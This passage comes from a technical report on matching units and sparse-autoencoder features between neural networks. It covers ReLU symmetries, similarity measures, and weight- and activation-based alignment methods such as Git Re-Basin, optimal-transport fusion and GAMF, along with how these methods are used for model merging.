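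ReLU networks have another symmetry that standardising cannot remove. Theus and colleagues show that a ReLU unit can be split without changing the network's function. In the three-unit network from the start of the report, unit A reads the first input with a weight of 1 and has an outgoing weight of 2. We can replace it with two units that read the same input with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and each have an outgoing weight of 2. On the input (1, 3), their activations are 0.3 and 0.7, so together they add 2 to the output, as unit A did. The new network computes the same function with four units instead of three, so the two graphs cannot be isomorphic.

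Co-activation measures how strongly two nodes of one network respond to the same inputs, for example by the correlation of their activations. Multiplying a node's activations by a positive constant does not change this correlation. Correlations are computed separately within each network, so the two networks need similar inputs but not identical ones. If the inputs differ in kind, the edges will differ too. Features for "Paris" and "fashion" will be active together more often in magazines than in railway timetables.

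Computing the angle between two feature directions requires no inputs once the SAE exists. Rotation preserves this angle, but rescaling single units can change it. For example, in a layer with two ReLU units, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. Doubling the first unit's activations and halving its outgoing weights keeps the network's function the same, but the directions become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are 53 degrees apart. Angles are more reliable in the residual stream, where the symmetry is a rotation.

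Causal influence measures how much changing one node's activation changes another's. For small changes, it is the derivative of the target's activation $h_j$ with respect to the source's activation $h_i$. Multiplying this derivative by $h_i/h_j$ makes it independent of how either activation is scaled. These edges come closest to describing a circuit, but they vary from input to input and take the most computation.

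The table compares the options. It assumes that an SAE's directions change along with the network it describes.

| Nodes | Edge value | Reordering units | Rescaling one ReLU unit | Rotating the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Weight between adjacent layers | Relabels the graph | Changes it | Changes weights into and out of the stream |
| Units | Correlation of activations | Relabels the graph | No effect | No effect |
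| SAE features | Angle between directions | No effect | Changes it if the SAE reads that layer | No effect |
| Units or SAE features | Relative causal influence | Relabels the graph at most | No effect | No effect |
| Input examples | Distance between activation vectors | No effect | Changes it in that unit's layer | No effect |

Klabunde and colleagues describe how transforming the whole space affects the distances and angles between input examples. Rotations and reflections preserve both. Shifts preserve only distances, and rescaling by a single factor preserves only angles. A general invertible linear map preserves neither.

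Edges can also record that one feature is a more specific version of another. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, warn that co-activation and similar directions can suggest such relations where none exist, since a redundant copy of a feature also activates with the original and points in a similar direction. Their method accepts a set of parent features only if the parents are usually active when the child is, their sum resembles the child's contribution, and the child explains something they do not. In a toy model with a known structure, the method recovered every set of parents, including sets of several parents, which a tree cannot represent.

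An early proposal from an online forum used another kind of tree. It starts from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a small layer, and treats the examples as points in that layer. Dense regions form clusters, perhaps one for dogs and one for cats. As the density threshold falls, the clusters merge, and the order of the mergers forms a tree. Matching the trees of two autoencoders would show which regions correspond, and these correspondences could be used to fit a map between the two spaces without paired inputs. An invertible linear map multiplies every density by the same constant, so it leaves the tree intact. Uneven stretching could change the tree, so the proposal would use transformations that preserve volume. It included no experiments, and its author was unsure how to keep the densities measurable without forcing a particular tree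 on the data. The matching also could not distinguish between branches of the same shape.

### How far the image analogy holds

Units or features take the place of keypoints. A keypoint's appearance can be replaced by any description in terms that both networks share, such as responses to the same inputs or associated words. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, described each of 2,048 SAE features from the language model GPT-2 Small by a small graph of the tokens, or word pieces, that occur together near its strong activations. They then grouped similar features and checked how well each group held a single type of token, such as punctuation or letters. Grouping by these graphs scored 0.760 out of 1, while grouping by plain token counts scored 0.854. They compared features within one dictionary, but token counts could also describe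 features of two models that split text into tokens in the same way.

Each keypoint in a photograph has two coordinates in the image plane, but a network's features have no equivalent position. A feature's direction has coordinates too, but they refer to axes that the other network doesn't share, and the feature's index in the dictionary is arbitrary. Image networks keep the input's plane, but a channel applies its detector everywhere in that plane and has no location of its own. The layer is the closest thing to a shared position, because both networks run from input to output, but it is very coarse.

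Distances identify features in a network less well than they identify keypoints in a flat image. A keypoint that lies 3 cm from one known point and 4 cm from another has at most two possible positions in the image. In a space of 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 or less in absolute value. Most pairs of unrelated features therefore look almost perpendicular, so only the edges between related features help much in identifying a node.

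Movement in a video corresponds to a rotation or shift of the activation space, since both preserve distances between points. Points in a video usually move only a little from one frame to the next, so a matcher can search near their previous positions. But two networks trained from different seeds have no previous alignment to search near, and the rotation between them can be any size.

Two networks can mix the same features differently across their units, which is the closest counterpart to bending in images. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) argues that common similarity scores fall further as more features share fewer units. Image matchers cope with bending by relying on short distances, which works for an arm because physical material holds its parts together. Nothing physical holds related features together, so whether small angles are preserved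 better than large ones has to be measured for each pair of networks.

An occluded keypoint corresponds to a feature missing from one network's graph. The network may never have learned the feature, the sampled inputs may never activate it, or the SAE may have failed to find it. Only the last two cases resemble occlusion, because the network still has the feature. Missing features may also cluster, as hidden keypoints do. A model trained on little French would probably lack many French features, so a penalty for leaving only one of two neighbours unmatched could still make sense. The analogy fails for deciding which matches are correct, because two networks share only their task and data, with no equivalent of the single object that determines which points correspond in two photographs.

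### Units or SAE features?

Researchers turned to SAE features largely because units seemed to mix unrelated things, but the 2026 findings that most units have one main role weaken that reason. Cammarata attributes a further 7% or so of neuron poles to two related roles and leaves only 2–4% unexplained, but acknowledges that these shares depend on the weakest activation counted and on what counts as one role. Tigges and colleagues wrote short descriptions of units that predicted with 95% accuracy whether a unit would fire on a passage, compared with random text, though they accept that some units have unrelated roles. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward units are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and built a method for tracing circuits on them.

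A graph of units can still be large. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many units 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold, so a graph of a single prediction has more nodes in larger models.

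Units are convenient for matching because they come with the network. They need no second training run, leave no reconstruction error, and don't depend on an SAE's seed. But a unit that is easy to interpret can still be hard to pair. Shone and Dunlap describe a unit in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this unit activates does not mention John, and matching by activations could easily give it a different partner than matching by output. Even units that are perfectly interpretable may not pair one to one if the networks differ in size. Cammarata reports that a small image network may have one unit for many kinds of car where a larger network has a unit for each kind.

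SAE features remain the natural nodes in the residual stream, and they may help wherever two networks mix their features differently. Longon and colleagues found that replacing units with SAE features improved linear prediction between pairs of image networks, and between image networks and brain recordings. This supports the idea that mixing hides some of what networks have in common, but linear prediction can combine many features, so the result doesn't show that individual features match one to one. For feed-forward layers of the same width, units now look like the sensible first choice of nodes, with SAE features as a check.

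### Three ways to compare two features

Scoring a candidate pair requires a measure of how alike the two features are. Suvorikova and colleagues define three such measures for SAEs trained at the same place in the same network. Let $h_j(x)$ be the activation of feature $j$ on input $x$, and let $d_j$ be its direction, scaled to length 1. Decoder similarity is the cosine between two directions:

$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = \langle d_j, d_k\rangle$$

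Activation similarity compares responses to the same inputs. It divides each activation by its root mean square over the inputs, written $r_j$ for feature $j$, and then averages the product, with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over inputs:

$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_j}{r_j}\cdot\frac{h_k}{r_k}\right]$$

Causal similarity compares what happens to the output when each feature is missing. If $F$ turns the layer's activations $a(x)$ into the network's output, then removing feature $j$ changes the output by $e_j(x) = F(a(x) - h_j(x)d_j) - F(a(x))$. With $m_j$ for the root mean square length of $e_j$, the measure is the average inner product of the scaled changes:

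$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \mathbb{E}\left\langle \frac{e_j}{m_j},\, \frac{e_k}{m_k}\right\rangle$$

Unlike correlation, activation similarity doesn't subtract each feature's average, so a high score between two features that are nearly always active means little. For example, two independent features that are each 1 on 90% of inputs and 0 on the rest have a similarity of 0.9. If each is 1 on only 1% of inputs, their similarity is 0.01.

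Two small examples prove that decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely. In the first, every activation is $zg$, where $g$ is a fixed direction and $z$ varies. One feature is active when $z$ is at most 2 and another when $z$ is above 2, and both point along $g$. Together they reconstruct every activation exactly. Their decoder similarity is 1, but their activation similarity is 0 because they are never active together. In the second example, the activations are $z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular. One feature points along $g_1$ and the other along $g_2$, and both have activation $z$. They also reconstruct every activation exactly, but their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1. In both examples, the two features complement each other within one reconstruction. The examples prove that neither score limits the other, but they don't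 show how often the scores disagree for plausible partners.

A feature's direction is an equally weak guide to its effect on the output. Suvorikova and colleagues construct two features whose directions share a large component but have small components of opposite sign. If the later layers ignore the shared component and respond linearly to the small ones, the two features push the output in opposite ways. Yet the cosine between their directions is 0.98 when the small components are a tenth the size of the shared one.

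Only decoder similarity needs a shared activation space, so it fails between different models. Even if both models have 768 coordinates, their axes don't correspond, so the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is meaningless. Activation similarity still works with paired inputs. Causal similarity also works if both models have the same set of possible outputs, with each model using its own $F$. Cosines within each model remain meaningful. If two features in model A have a cosine of 0.6, their partners in model B should have a similar one. Graph matching can therefore use these cosines as edges within each network.

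### The size of the problem

With 16,384 features on each side, there are 16,384², or about 2.7 × 10⁸, candidate pairs, and about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ pairs of those pairs. At four bytes per number, the scores for single pairs take about 1 gigabyte, while a full table of scores for pairs of pairs would take almost 290 petabytes.

A factorised objective replaces the large table with one table of edges per network, about 5.4 × 10⁸ numbers in total, but it rules out most soft penalties.

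Layer-by-layer matching pairs units only with units at the same depth. For two networks with 12 feed-forward layers of 3,072 units each, matching all the units at once involves about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ pairs of pairs. Matching each layer separately involves about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, which is 1,728 times fewer. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) gives some support for matching within layers, because each feed-forward layer of a transformer can reorder its units independently of the others. Matching by layer fails if one network does at layer 4 what the other does at layer 6, and networks of different depths have no obvious pairing of layers.

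Pruning discards unlikely pairs before the solver starts. If each of the 16,384 features keeps its 20 best candidates by a quickly computed score, such as activation similarity, 327,680 pairs remain. If each feature also has edges to only 10 neighbours, every candidate pair interacts with 10 × 20 = 200 others, which leaves about 66 million interactions to score. However, the solver cannot recover a true partner that is not among the 20 candidates, and features that merely look alike may fill those places. Dropping rarely active features to save space is also risky. In Suvorikova and colleagues' comparison of SAEs from different seeds, the weakest features held about 10% of the activation energy but accounted for 28–40% of the mismatch.

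Matching pairs known in advance help most, because they can turn the quadratic problem into a linear one. With 100 such pairs, a researcher can describe every other feature by its 100 edges to the known ones. These lists of numbers are comparable across the two networks, so a single linear assignment can match the remaining features. Two image classifiers trained on the same task already have some known pairs, because they share the same input pixels and, as Klabunde and colleagues note, their output classes have fixed meanings. Confident matches from an earlier round can serve as further known pairs, but a wrong one puts an error into the description of every other feature.

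## Matching neurons by their connection weights

The most literal way to apply graph matching to two networks is to treat their units as nodes and their weights as edges. Two units then match if their weights to and from other matched units are similar. The method needs only the weights, so it works even when the training data is private or lost. Most of the researchers who developed it wanted to merge networks rather than interpret them, so they judged a matching by how well the merged network performed.

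### The layered objective

Suppose networks A and B have the same architecture, with $L$ weight matrices and therefore $L-1$ hidden layers. Ainsworth and colleagues look for the permutation matrices $P_1, \dots, P_{L-1}$ that maximise

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\langle W_\ell^A,\; P_\ell\, W_\ell^B\, P_{\ell-1}^\top \right\rangle$$

where $\langle X, Y\rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. $P_0$ and $P_L$ are the identity, because both networks have their inputs and output classes in the same order. As in the factorised form of quadratic assignment, maximising this sum also minimises the squared distance between the two sets of weights.

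The objective multiplies the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ in A by the weight from $j$'s partner to $i$'s partner in B. Each product depends on the choice of both partners, which makes the problem quadratic. The best partner for a unit depends on the pairings in the layers before and after it. In a network with one hidden layer, those layers are the input and output, whose units have fixed partners, so linear assignment solves the problem exactly. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for two or more hidden layers.

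They also give a small example of how a later layer can decide the pairing in an earlier one. Networks A and B each have two hidden layers of two units, and both output roughly their input $x$, which is positive. In both networks, the first-layer units compute $x$ and $1.01x$, but only the first unit's signal reaches the output in A, and only the second's does in B. On the first-layer weights alone, leaving the units in place scores 2.0201 and swapping them scores 2.0200. However, leaving them in place averages the connections that carry the signal in each network with unused ones in the other, and the merged network outputs about $0.5x$. Swapping the units in both layers raises the score over all layers from 2.03 to 4.02, and the merged network outputs $1.005x$.

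### Optimal-transport fusion

*Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* (Singh and Jaggi, 2019) aligns networks one layer at a time, from input to output. At each layer, the method first rearranges A's incoming weights to account for the matching of the previous layer. It then gives every unit in A an equal share of a total mass of 1 and moves this mass onto the units of B, minimizing the sum of mass times distance, where the distance between two units is measured between their incoming weights. If the layer has four units in A and two in B, each unit in B receives as much mass as two units in A hold, and its aligned weights are an average of those of the units that sent it mass. The method can therefore merge networks of different widths. When the widths are equal, there is always an optimal solution that is one-to-one, so each layer amounts to a linear assignment.

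Singh and Jaggi merged two VGG11 image networks that each classified about 90% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Averaging the weights without alignment gave a network with 17% accuracy, and aligning them first gave 86%. For two ResNet18 networks with 93% accuracy, the merged network's accuracy was 18% without alignment and 77% with it. Further training made the aligned averages slightly more accurate than the original networks.

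The method's weakness is that it does not use outgoing weights and never revisits a layer. In the example with two hidden layers, it would leave the units in place.

### Graph-matching fusion

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Neural Network Fusion via Graph Matching*, kept the quadratic problem and adapted Gold and Rangarajan's graduated assignment to it. They score the match between a connection of weight $w$ in one network and one of weight $w'$ in the other as $\exp(-(w-w')^2/\sigma)$, with $\sigma = 2$. The support for pairing unit $i$ of network A with unit $s$ of network B in layer $\ell$ is

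$$R_\ell[i,s] = \sum_j e^{-(\hat W^A_\ell[i,j]-W^B_\ell[s,j])^2/\sigma} + \sum_k e^{-(\hat W^A_{\ell+1}[k,i]-W^B_{\ell+1}[k,s])^2/\sigma}$$

where $\hat W^A$ contains A's weights after the units of the neighbouring layers have moved to the positions of their current partners in B. The first sum compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights. The algorithm, GAMF, runs as follows:

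1. Give every hidden layer a table of match strengths with random starting values.
2. Compute the support $R_\ell$ for every layer from the current tables of its neighbours.
3. Replace each layer's table with $\exp(R_\ell/\tau)$ and normalise its rows and columns as in graduated assignment.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tables settle, lower $\tau$ by 10%, and start again from step 2. With a starting value of 0.05, $\tau$ falls below its minimum of 0.005 after 22 reductions.
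5. Repeat step 2 with the Hungarian algorithm in place of step 3, which turns the tables into permutations.
6. Reorder one network and average the weights.

The algorithm never builds the full table of scores for pairs of pairs. Liu and colleagues tried a commercial solver, but this table was too large for it on all but their smallest networks.

The exponential resembles the soft penalties from computer vision, but it probably has little effect here. For two weights that differ by 0.2, the score is 0.9802, almost exactly $1 - 0.2^2/2$. Most weights in a large trained network are smaller than 0.2, so GAMF comes close to minimising the squared distance between the networks, as Ainsworth and colleagues do.

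GAMF helped most when the two networks had learned from different data. Liu and colleagues trained two VGG11 networks on different mixtures of the CIFAR-10 classes, and the networks reached 69% and 72% accuracy. Merging them with optimal-transport fusion gave 10% accuracy, which is chance, while merging them with GAMF gave 37%. For four networks trained on the same mixture, the two methods tied at about 73%.

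### Git Re-Basin's weight matching

Ainsworth and colleagues' method, which they call weight matching, uses definite permutations throughout. If all layers except $\ell$ stay fixed, the objective depends on $P_\ell$ alone and becomes a linear assignment with the similarity table

$$S_\ell = W_\ell^A P_{\ell-1} (W_\ell^B)^\top + (W_{\ell+1}^A)^\top P_{\ell+1} W_{\ell+1}^B$$

The algorithm starts with every permutation equal to the identity. It visits the hidden layers in random order, computes $S_\ell$ for each, and finds the best $P_\ell$ with a linear assignment solver. It repeats this pass until no permutation changes. The total score never falls and there are finitely many permutations, so the algorithm must stop, though perhaps at a local optimum. It took 3 seconds for a network with three layers of 512 units and 33 seconds for a ResNet50. In a few trials with shuffled copies of a network,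 it recovered the known permutation exactly in three or four passes.

The three methods can be compared on the same pair of VGG11 networks, which Singh and Jaggi published. The original networks have accuracies of 90.3% and 90.5%.

| Method | Information used for each layer | Accuracy of the merged network |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging without alignment | None | 17.0% |
| Optimal-transport fusion | Incoming weights, one pass | 86.0% |
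| Weight matching | Incoming and outgoing weights, repeated passes | 86.6% |
| GAMF | Incoming and outgoing weights, repeated passes | 87.0% |

On this pair, the quadratic methods gain only about one percentage point. The gap was much larger when Ainsworth and colleagues merged two ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Weight matching gave 51% accuracy, compared with 1.4% for optimal-transport fusion. When they limited weight matching to a single pass, its accuracy fell to about 7%, so most of the advantage came from returning to earlier layers. But 51% is far below the accuracy of about 76% that a ResNet50 normally reaches.

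### How rescaling misleads the comparison

The three-unit ReLU network from the start of the report shows what happens when one unit has a different scale. A copy of this network has its units in the order C, A, B, with unit A's incoming weights divided by five and its outgoing weight multiplied by five.

| Unit in the copy | Weight on first input | Weight on second input | Bias | Outgoing weight | Original unit |
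|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 3 | C |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | A, rescaled |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | B |

The copy computes the same function as the original; for example, both output 5 on the input (1, 3). To score a pair of units, we multiply each of the four numbers of one unit by the corresponding number of the other and add the products. The table shows the scores.

| Original unit | Copy's unit 1 | Copy's unit 2 | Copy's unit 3 |
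|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 20.2 | −2 |
| B | −2 | −10 | 2 |
| C | 15 | 30.2 | −2 |

The correct pairing, A–2, B–3 and C–1, scores 20.2 + 2 + 15 = 37.2. Pairing A with 1 and C with 2 scores 7 + 30.2 + 2 = 39.2, so weight matching returns the wrong pairing. C has the largest outgoing weight in the original, so it scores highly when paired with the rescaled unit, whose outgoing weight is also large. Without the rescaling, the correct pairing would score 22 and the wrong one 16.

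Even the correct pairing can produce a poor merge. Averaging A with its rescaled copy gives an incoming weight of 0.6 and an outgoing weight of 6. On the input (1, 3), the merged unit therefore contributes 3.6 instead of 2, and the network outputs 6.6 instead of 5.

The remedy is to divide each unit's incoming weights and bias by their combined length and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. The original and the copy then differ only in the order of their units. In a deeper network, this has to start at the first layer, because rescaling one layer changes the incoming weights of the next. Two networks trained with the same recipe may need this rescaling less, because training commonly includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. The penalty is lowest when a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal length, so it pushes both networks towards the same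 scale. Nothing ensures this for networks trained with different recipes.

### Transformers

Weight matching alone hardly works on transformers. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) tested an extended version on pairs of independently trained models. The extended method first estimates the rotation between the two residual streams from all the weights that read from or write to them. It then pairs attention heads by the products of their weight matrices, and finally pairs feed-forward units by linear assignment. The table shows the loss barriers for an image transformer (ViT-Base) and two language models from the Pythia family.

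| Method | ViT-Base | Pythia, 160 million parameters | Pythia, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging without alignment | 6.57 | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.50 | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching | 2.00 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Dual learned matching | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Theus and colleagues introduced learned matching, which starts from the weight-matching solution and adjusts it by gradient descent to lower the loss of the merged network. Li and Shen's dual version adjusts both networks instead of only one and also covers the changes within attention heads that leave the function the same. For a language model, a barrier of 6.04 means that the worst network on the line between the two originals gives the correct next token a typical probability about 420 times lower than they do. With a barrier of 0.18, the probability is only 1.2 times lower.

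The barrier stayed low for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of about the same size, so size alone doesn't determine whether the method works. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialisation and optimisation also matter.

These results are weak evidence about whether individual units were matched correctly. Li and Shen kept the pairing of heads and feed-forward units fixed at the weight-matching solution and learned only the rotations and other continuous changes. When they let the pairing change too, no pair changed. The continuous changes therefore reduced the barrier from 6.04 to 0.18 while the pairing stayed the same. Weight matching may have found the right pairs, with only the rotation being poor. It is also possible that the continuous changes compensated for wrong pairs, since the algorithm chose the pairs using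 the poor rotation and Li and Shen describe permutations as hard to optimise in their setting. Repeating the experiment with random pairs would help to distinguish these explanations.

Theus and colleagues also found that merging improves when the alignment can blend units, although the transformed network then no longer computes exactly the same function. Their framework covers transformers of different widths as well. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to models that send each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. In these models, both the experts and the units within each expert can be reordered.

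### Matching several networks

Separate matchings between three networks A, B and C can contradict one another. For example, unit 5 of A may match unit 9 of B, and unit 9 of B may match unit 2 of C, while the direct matching between A and C pairs unit 5 with unit 7. A set of matchings without such contradictions is cycle-consistent. Liu and colleagues guarantee cycle consistency by matching every network to one shared ordering. If $U^{(1)}$ and $U^{(2)}$ match networks 1 and 2 to that ordering, then $U^{(1)}U^{(2)\top}$ matches them to each other. Their method merged four small LeNet networks, each about 62% accurate on CIFAR-10, into one with 34% accuracy, compared with 14% for optimal-transport fusion.

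Contradictions can also test the matchings when the true correspondence is unknown. If separately computed matchings agree around most cycles, the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, though a consistent bias in the method could still produce it. Enforcing cycle consistency removes this test, so someone who wants to interpret the units should first match each pair of networks separately and count the contradictions.

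Ainsworth and colleagues merge several networks by repeatedly aligning each one with the average of the others. They merged five networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The merged network's test loss was 43% below the originals' average, but its accuracy was slightly lower, at 98.3% compared with 98.5–98.7%. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that the average is a poor target for alignment because an average of networks that are not yet aligned usually performs badly. It proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, so eight networks need three stages.

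### Federated and continual learning

In federated learning, several parties train copies of a network on their own data, and a server repeatedly merges the copies. Liu and colleagues used GAMF for the merging step. With five parties and CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 81.0% with plain averaging to 82.8%. With ten parties and Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of images, it rose from 17.4% to 20.4%. The gains are modest, probably because the parties restart from the same merged network in every round, so their units mostly stay in the same order. GAMF also took about 40–75% longer than optimal-transport fusion. *Differentially Private Pre-Trained Model Fusion using Decentralized Federated Graph Matching* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses the risk that shared weights can reveal training data. The system adds random noise to the weights and activations before matching, then filters out some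 of the noise's effect on the merged network. It was tested on medical tasks as well as standard image sets.

In continual learning, a network learns one task after another and should not forget the earlier ones. Chen, Wuerkaixi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without Isolation*, train a new network for each task and merge it with the old one by graph matching. In the early layers, where tasks tend to need the same features, they pair similar channels. In the deeper layers, they pair channels with low similarity, so that the new task takes over channels that the old task uses little. Their method outperformed earlier methods on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

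### Does a good merge show that the partners correspond?

There is a good argument that networks with aligned units should merge well. Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* for units aligned by their activations before the nonlinearity. Alignment keeps each layer's activations in the interpolated networks closer to those in the originals, which gives a tighter upper bound on the interpolated networks' loss. A good merge doesn't imply that the units are aligned, because networks can merge well for other reasons.

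*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that sufficiently wide networks can be averaged without any permutation and keep roughly their original accuracy. Width can therefore make a merge succeed even when the neurons are paired arbitrarily.

For example, suppose two ReLU classifiers without biases each have four hidden units. Network A uses only units 1 and 2, network B uses only units 3 and 4, and all other weights are zero. Averaging the networks halves the incoming and outgoing weights of every working unit, so each unit makes a quarter of its original contribution. The merged network outputs $(f_A + f_B)/4$, where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the original outputs. Dividing by 4 doesn't change which class has the highest score, so the merged network predicts the same class as an ensemble that adds the two networks' outputs, even though every pair consists of a working unit and an unused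 one.

Trained networks don't separate this cleanly, but *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) studies merged networks in which the two models' computations run approximately independently. This doesn't explain every successful merge, since in Ainsworth and colleagues' experiments averaging did badly without alignment and much better with the permutation. The reduction in the barrier compared with an unaligned or randomly aligned merge is therefore better evidence than a low barrier alone. Even a large reduction shows only that the weights are compatible as a whole, not that two matched neurons respond to the same property of the input.

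Two units can also have the same activations on real data despite very different weights. If two pixels always have the same value in real images, a unit with a weight of 1 on the first pixel and a unit with a weight of 1 on the second have identical activations. The inner product of their weight vectors is zero, so weight matching gives them no similarity. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) analyses the general case, in which a layer's inputs occupy only some of the available directions. Weight differences in the unused directions don't affect activations on the data, but they still affect a direct comparison of the weights. Comparing activations on real inputs avoids this problem.

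Bürgin and colleagues also studied networks designed to make matching unnecessary. Some designs fix a random subset of each unit's weights in advance, using the same values in every run, so that swapping the learned weights of two units changes what the network computes. If this works, each feature ends up at the same unit in every run. But a unit's learned weights on correlated inputs can often compensate for its fixed weights, and then features still end up at different units. Whether the design works depends on how much more weight a unit needs to represent a feature that better fits another unit's fixed weights.

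### Limits of width and architecture

Narrow networks are hard to merge. Ainsworth and colleagues found that ResNet20 networks of standard width kept a clear barrier on CIFAR-10 after weight matching, and that the barrier fell to zero as they made the networks wider. They suggest that the algorithm may miss a good permutation, or that narrow networks may differ by more than a permutation. The second would be expected if narrow networks have to mix more features in each unit, since two networks could then mix them differently. Very wide networks may merge well even when neurons are paired arbitrarily, so a good merge may not mean that the paired neurons correspond.

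The method also depends on a shared architecture. Both GAMF and the original weight matching need layers of equal width, and optimal-transport fusion still needs the same number of layers. Li and Shen's method requires the same dimensions and the same way of splitting text into tokens. Even with a shared architecture, Ainsworth and colleagues list failures for networks early in training, for some learning rates, and for ConvNeXt, an image architecture in which few units can be reordered.

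Their constructed counterexample shows why matching within layers can fail even when two networks contain the same features. The task is to detect points with a negative first coordinate and a positive second coordinate. One network tests the second coordinate in its first hidden layer and the first coordinate in its second, while the other runs the same tests in the opposite order. Both classify every point correctly, but because the corresponding tests are in different layers, none of the four possible permutations gives a good merge.

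## Matching units by their responses to the same inputs

A simpler alternative to matching weights is to run the same inputs through both networks and compare how their units respond. Each unit then has a response profile, the list of its activations on those inputs. Profiles are comparable even between networks with different architectures, because a given position in every list corresponds to the same input. Unlike in weight matching, the similarity of two units doesn't depend on how the other units are paired, so linear assignment can find the best one-to-one pairing exactly.

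The usual measure of similarity is correlation. For unit $i$ of network A and unit $s$ of network B, with activations $h$, means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, it is

$$r_{is} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(h_i-\mu_i)(h_s-\mu_s)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_s}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and, for image channels, over positions in the image. As with correlations within one network, rescaling a unit leaves $r_{is}$ unchanged.

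### Three ways to turn correlations into pairs

Suppose network A has units P, Q and R, network B has units X, Y and Z, and their correlations are as follows.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| R | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Best-match pairing gives each unit of A the most similar unit of B, so P, Q and R all get X. One-to-one assignment picks P–Y, Q–X and R–Z, with a total similarity of 1.9. A third rule, mutual nearest neighbours, accepts a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. Only P–X qualifies, because X is more similar to P than to Q or R.

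Best-match pairing is useful for checking whether a unit has a counterpart anywhere in the other network. Merging two networks requires a permutation, which only one-to-one assignment provides, but this rule also forces pairs such as R–Z, which has a correlation of 0.3. Mutual nearest neighbours avoids most forced pairs but also leaves Q unmatched, despite its correlation of 0.8 with X. It is also the least demanding rule for very large networks after best-match pairing, since a program only has to store the best partner found so far for each unit.

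*Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (Uriot and Izzo, 2020) used response matching to help genetic algorithms combine two "parent" networks without destroying what the parents had learned. It aligned the parents' units by correlation, or by a related method that compares weighted sums of units, and then averaged the weights. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the merged networks had a lower validation loss than their parents.

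### Convergent Learning

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, ran the first systematic test of how many units have partners. Using a design based on the early image network AlexNet, they trained four networks on ImageNet from different seeds. All four classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation images correctly. They recorded every channel's activations on the validation set and compared two of the networks layer by layer. The table shows how many channels in the first network had a partner in the second with a correlation above 0.5.

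| Convolutional layer | Channels | Share with a partner above 0.5 | Lowest error of a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 83% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 256 | 63% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 384 | 37% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 384 | 8% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 256 | 25% | 0.44 |

The best pairs in every layer were almost identical. Best-match pairing and one-to-one assignment gave most first-layer channels the same partner, but where the partners differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of channels for the same purpose. If one network has six channels for faces and the other has five, one-to-one assignment has to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated channel.

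Using correlation doesn't seem to be the reason some units lack partners. Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one activation from another, even when the relation isn't linear. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

A unit may lack a match because the other network spreads the same feature over several units. To look for such cases, Li and colleagues trained linear maps to predict each channel of one network from all the channels of the other, with a penalty that pushes the maps' weights towards zero. The maps still worked well when they used an average of 4.7 channels per prediction in the first layer and 2.5 in the second.

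The maps did poorly in the deeper layers. The last column of the table gives their lowest errors. For comparison, the most heavily penalised maps, which should predict very little, had errors of about 0.5 in every layer. A light penalty lowered the error in all five layers compared with no penalty, which suggests that the maps hadn't finished training, and Li and colleagues say they don't fully understand the poor results. The high errors therefore don't establish that the deeper layers learned different things. The 8% in the fourth layer reliably measures how many units have a close single partner, but it is weak evidence of how much the two layers have in common.

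### Comparing only when units are active

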